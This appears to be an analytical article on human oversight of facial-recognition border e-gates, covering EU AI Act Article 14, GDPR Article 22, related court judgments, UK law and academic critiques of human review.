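Article 14 puts particular emphasis on automation bias in systems that advise a person who then decides. An e-gate opens unless the officer intervenes, so the officer is more likely to fail by not looking at all. Article 14 covers that failure only if "automatically relying" on an output includes never checking it.

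### Two people for each identification

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, where AI identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Under the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of them can be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log both checks.

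At a gate, this rule would require two officers to check every accepted traveller, because opening the door is an action based on the identification. Suppose each officer would recognise 60% of impostors. If they judged independently and either could block the traveller, an impostor would get past both 16% of the time, compared with 40% for one officer. In practice, both would know the gate had found a match, so their mistakes would overlap and the true figure would probably be between 16% and 40%.

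Ten busy gates admit about 40 people a minute. Two five-second checks on each person would take 400 seconds of work every minute, which would require the full attention of nearly seven officers.

Border agencies may be exempt from this requirement. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An agency therefore needs such a law to skip the check and cannot waive it just because the hall is busy. But Article 14 sets no lighter check in its place, so an exempt system would have to meet only the general requirements.

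### What the agency must do and record

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer, which at a border is usually the border agency. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. An agency bound by this rule would struggle to defend the hour of informal training that British monitoring officers received.

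High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and deployers must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the log must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who confirmed the result.

Investigators could use these records to trace who approved an impostor, and skilled examiners could recheck the matches while the agency still had them. But no one could identify a false match from the log alone. An entry naming two officers shows that both confirmed an identification, but it doesn't show whether either of them compared the faces.

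Public agencies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system. An agency could include test results showing how many errors its officers catch, but the Act does not require them.

### Whether these rules cover an e-gate

All these duties depend on whether the system is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and two entries are especially relevant to gates:

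- Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be.
- Point 7(d) covers AI that authorities use in border control to detect, recognise or identify people. It excludes the verification of travel documents.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the most detailed guide to both. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission (2026) acknowledges that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

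One of the Commission's examples is a passport-chip gate, where software compares a traveller's face with the photograph on the chip. This is verification, so point 1(a) does not cover it. Point 7(d) is harder to apply because its exclusion mentions documents but not faces, and the gate is arguably recognising a person as well as checking a document.

The Commission seems to think that point 7(d) doesn't cover this gate either. In its view, a check for masks or other spoofing does not by itself make a system high-risk when travellers present themselves for one-to-one verification against their travel document. The Commission would have little reason to say this if the face comparison already made the gate high-risk. Article 14 therefore probably does not apply to the most common kind of e-gate, although a court could disagree.

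Having an officer beside the gate does not affect whether the system counts as high-risk. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so an agency cannot take a system off the high-risk list just by adding a supervisor.

The Commission considers the same gate to be remote biometric identification if it also compares the traveller's face with a criminal database, such as Interpol's. But it does not apply that label to a scanner that checks faces against a terrorism watchlist at the entrance to a fenced public event. It considers visitors there to be actively involved because they know about the check and deliberately face the camera.

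Travellers at a gate deliberately face the camera too. The examples may be consistent because travellers knowingly take part in the passport check but not in the criminal search. The draft doesn't give this explanation, and clear notices at the gate would weaken it.

A gate that searches a gallery of expected travellers would probably not count as remote if the travellers step up to a camera. The Commission extends this reasoning to a "smart corridor" that recognises registered visitors at a concert or stadium without stopping them. That example fits members of a programme such as Global Entry better than people whose photographs come from a visa application, because visa applicants may never have chosen to register for a corridor.

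Point 7(d), however, does not depend on whether people take an active part. A gallery gate identifies people for border control, and the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* lists live facial recognition at crossing points as a high-risk example. Such a gate would probably have to meet Article 14's general requirements, but not the two-person check.

It is also unclear whether gates that use the Entry/Exit System (EES) count as carrying out verification. A gate may compare an enrolled visitor with the image in that person's own EES file, which is a one-to-one comparison. But the Commission describes verification as a comparison with data on a device or document, or in an encrypted database to which only the individual holds the key, and travellers do not hold a key to the EES. The Commission may not have meant to exclude this kind of check.

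| System | Remote biometric identification, point 1(a) | Border identification, point 7(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate that compares the face with the passport chip | No | Probably not |
| The same gate, with a search of a criminal database | Yes, in the Commission's view | Probably |
| Gate that compares the face with the traveller's EES file | Probably not | Unsettled |
| Gate that searches a gallery while the traveller faces a camera | Probably not | Probably |
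| Walk-through corridor for people who registered for it | Probably not | Probably |
| Walk-through corridor for people who did not register | Unsettled, but more likely | Probably |

Adding other software can bring an ordinary gate within the rules. If AI scored each traveller's security or migration risk and guards used the score to choose whom to refer, the system would be high-risk under point 7(b). The Commission assesses connected components together, so a provider could not avoid this classification by selling the scoring software separately. Software that detects a morphed passport photograph counts as document verification at the border and falls outside point 7(d).

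The Act does not govern Border Force's gates in Britain.

### From December 2027 to the end of 2030

Agencies with high-risk systems still have time to prepare. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, from the legal site Eduverse, reproduces the separate transitional rules for large EU databases.

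| System | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| New high-risk border system | From 2 December 2027 |
| Existing high-risk system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| AI component of a large EU database, in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

The large databases include the EES and the Schengen Information System. A gate is national equipment that connects to them, so it is probably not one of their components. On that reading, existing high-risk gates would have until August 2030.

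Once a provider has lawfully put one gate of a given design on the market, that grace period also covers new units of the same design. An airport could therefore install an old model in 2029 that need not comply with Article 14 until August 2030.

European standards bodies were supposed to specify how providers could meet the requirements, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Providers therefore have no harmonised standard that sets out what effective oversight of a gate involves.

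### When a decision is solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law with suitable safeguards, and sets stricter conditions for sensitive data such as biometrics. In the consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), "solely" means without meaningful human intervention.

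A person's formal role in a decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 concerned a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from the agency. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, splitting the work between two organisations could have left the applicant without effective protection.

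The Schengen Borders Code requires a guard to monitor the results and authorise each crossing. If the guard approves every match without examining it, the SCHUFA judgment suggests that the face comparison is the real decision. The analogy is imperfect because the court wanted to close a gap between two organisations, whereas one border agency can be responsible for both the gate and the guard.

An admission classed as solely automated could still be lawful, since a law can authorise such decisions. Classing it that way would also do little to stop impostors, because Article 22 protects the person affected by a decision, and an impostor whom the gate has let in has no reason to challenge it.

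If an impostor enters using someone else's passport, the EES could record a visit the passport's owner never made and later list the owner as having overstayed. The owner could demand that the authorities correct the record, but only after discovering the mistake. It is less clear whether the owner could use Article 22 to challenge the gate's decision to admit the impostor.

When a gate refuses someone, it normally sends them to an officer, and the short delay this causes is unlikely to have a similarly significant effect. The important decision is whether the officer lets them enter. An officer who questions the traveller and examines the passport makes that decision, but one who refuses entry only because the machine found no match is closer to the lender in SCHUFA.

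In its June 2022 judgment on passenger data, the court explained more fully what human review should involve. National units automatically search airline booking data for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court cited figures showing that human reviewers had cleared at least five of every six people flagged in 2018 and 2019.

The court required a person to review each match before authorities took action that adversely affected the passenger. Reviewers need clear and objective criteria, and their units must keep records that allow others to check whether the processing was lawful. If the reviewer and the computer disagree, the reviewer's conclusion should prevail. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because people might be unable to find out why the system had flagged them.

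The judgment concerned passenger data and did not set rules for e-gates, but it is a useful model for the referrals desk. An officer there should have reasons for confirming or rejecting a refusal and record them. The judgment is much less useful for wrong acceptances, because it requires people to review the passengers the computer flags, not those it clears.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

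Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

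The Act allows more automated decisions than the GDPR if organisations inform people, let them challenge the result and offer human intervention. Decisions that use biometric identification or other sensitive data remain more restricted. Without explicit consent, they generally must serve a substantial public interest and have a basis in law or a contract.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has long advised that human review must be more than a token gesture. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against the system, and they should weigh its output alongside other information. If they routinely agree and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may in effect be solely automated.

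Granting American visitors leave to enter when they pass through a British gate is a decision with a clear legal effect. The stronger reading is that this decision is solely automated, although the law authorises it. The Home Office could argue that a person was involved because a monitoring officer could have rejected the visitor. But the Act's test is involvement in taking the decision, and an officer who never looked at the visitor contributed nothing to it.

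The safeguards could help a visitor who received the wrong kind of leave, such as someone who needed an officer's permission to work. That person could ask an officer to correct the mistake.

A refused traveller already gets human intervention at the referrals desk. That intervention is meaningful if the officer has enough time and information to judge the case independently. An officer with the traveller's passport and a few minutes for questions is much more likely to meet that test than one watching a row of gates.

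### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and identifies two problems. People often cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its errors. The policies can then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by promising that a person will check it, even if nobody has shown that the check works. When something goes wrong, blame can fall on that person rather than on the officials who chose the system.

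Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works as intended. The public or its representatives would review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the system.

Article 14 requires suitable controls, but Green's rule would also require evidence that people use them successfully. Under that rule, a border agency would have to test whether officers catch false matches under realistic staffing and traffic. This addresses the main weakness in the law, which is that a monitoring officer can have every control the Act requires and still miss impostors.

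Under a strict version of the rule, an agency might have to withdraw an accurate gate because its monitoring officers caught few errors. The manual checks that replaced it might admit more impostors. White and colleagues found that passport officers make mistakes too, and ordinary passport desks have never had to pass such a test. An agency should be able to defend a gate by its measured accuracy, as long as it does not count untested supervision as an additional safeguard.

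The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, shares some of Green's doubts. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) challenges several common beliefs about automation. *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, includes the belief that human supervision means a decision is not automated. Another myth is that systems reliably hand over to people in unusual situations, but a system that is confident in a false match does not hand over.

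According to Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), the EDPS asks for operators who have the information and expertise to judge a system's decisions, and who can override them without fear of repercussions. That last condition is more specific than anything in Article 14, and it matters to an officer under pressure to keep a queue moving.

In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) recommends more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Other regulators supervise national border forces, so the checklist is advisory for those forces.

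### What human review still provides

One reply to Green is that human review has value even when it catches few errors. In *Better together*, Corrêa (2025) identifies two arguments for oversight in the literature: people can help reduce bias and error, and assigning oversight to a named person can make someone accountable. A person can also hear an objection that the software was not designed to consider.

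This reply is convincing for refused travellers. Someone whose face has changed since the passport photograph can explain why, show another document and ask for a supervisor. The officer does not have to be better than the algorithm at matching faces, because the traveller can supply new information. Replacing the officer with a more accurate algorithm would reduce wrongful refusals, but travellers who were still wrongly refused would have nobody to persuade.

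Letting people contest decisions doesn't help catch impostors, because nobody at the gate has both the knowledge and the incentive to object. The accountability argument is also weaker in these cases. A log may record which officer was monitoring, but holding that officer responsible would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The managers who set the threshold, the number of gates per officer and the length of each stint had far more influence over the outcome, so an accountability rule should require the agency to record their decisions too.
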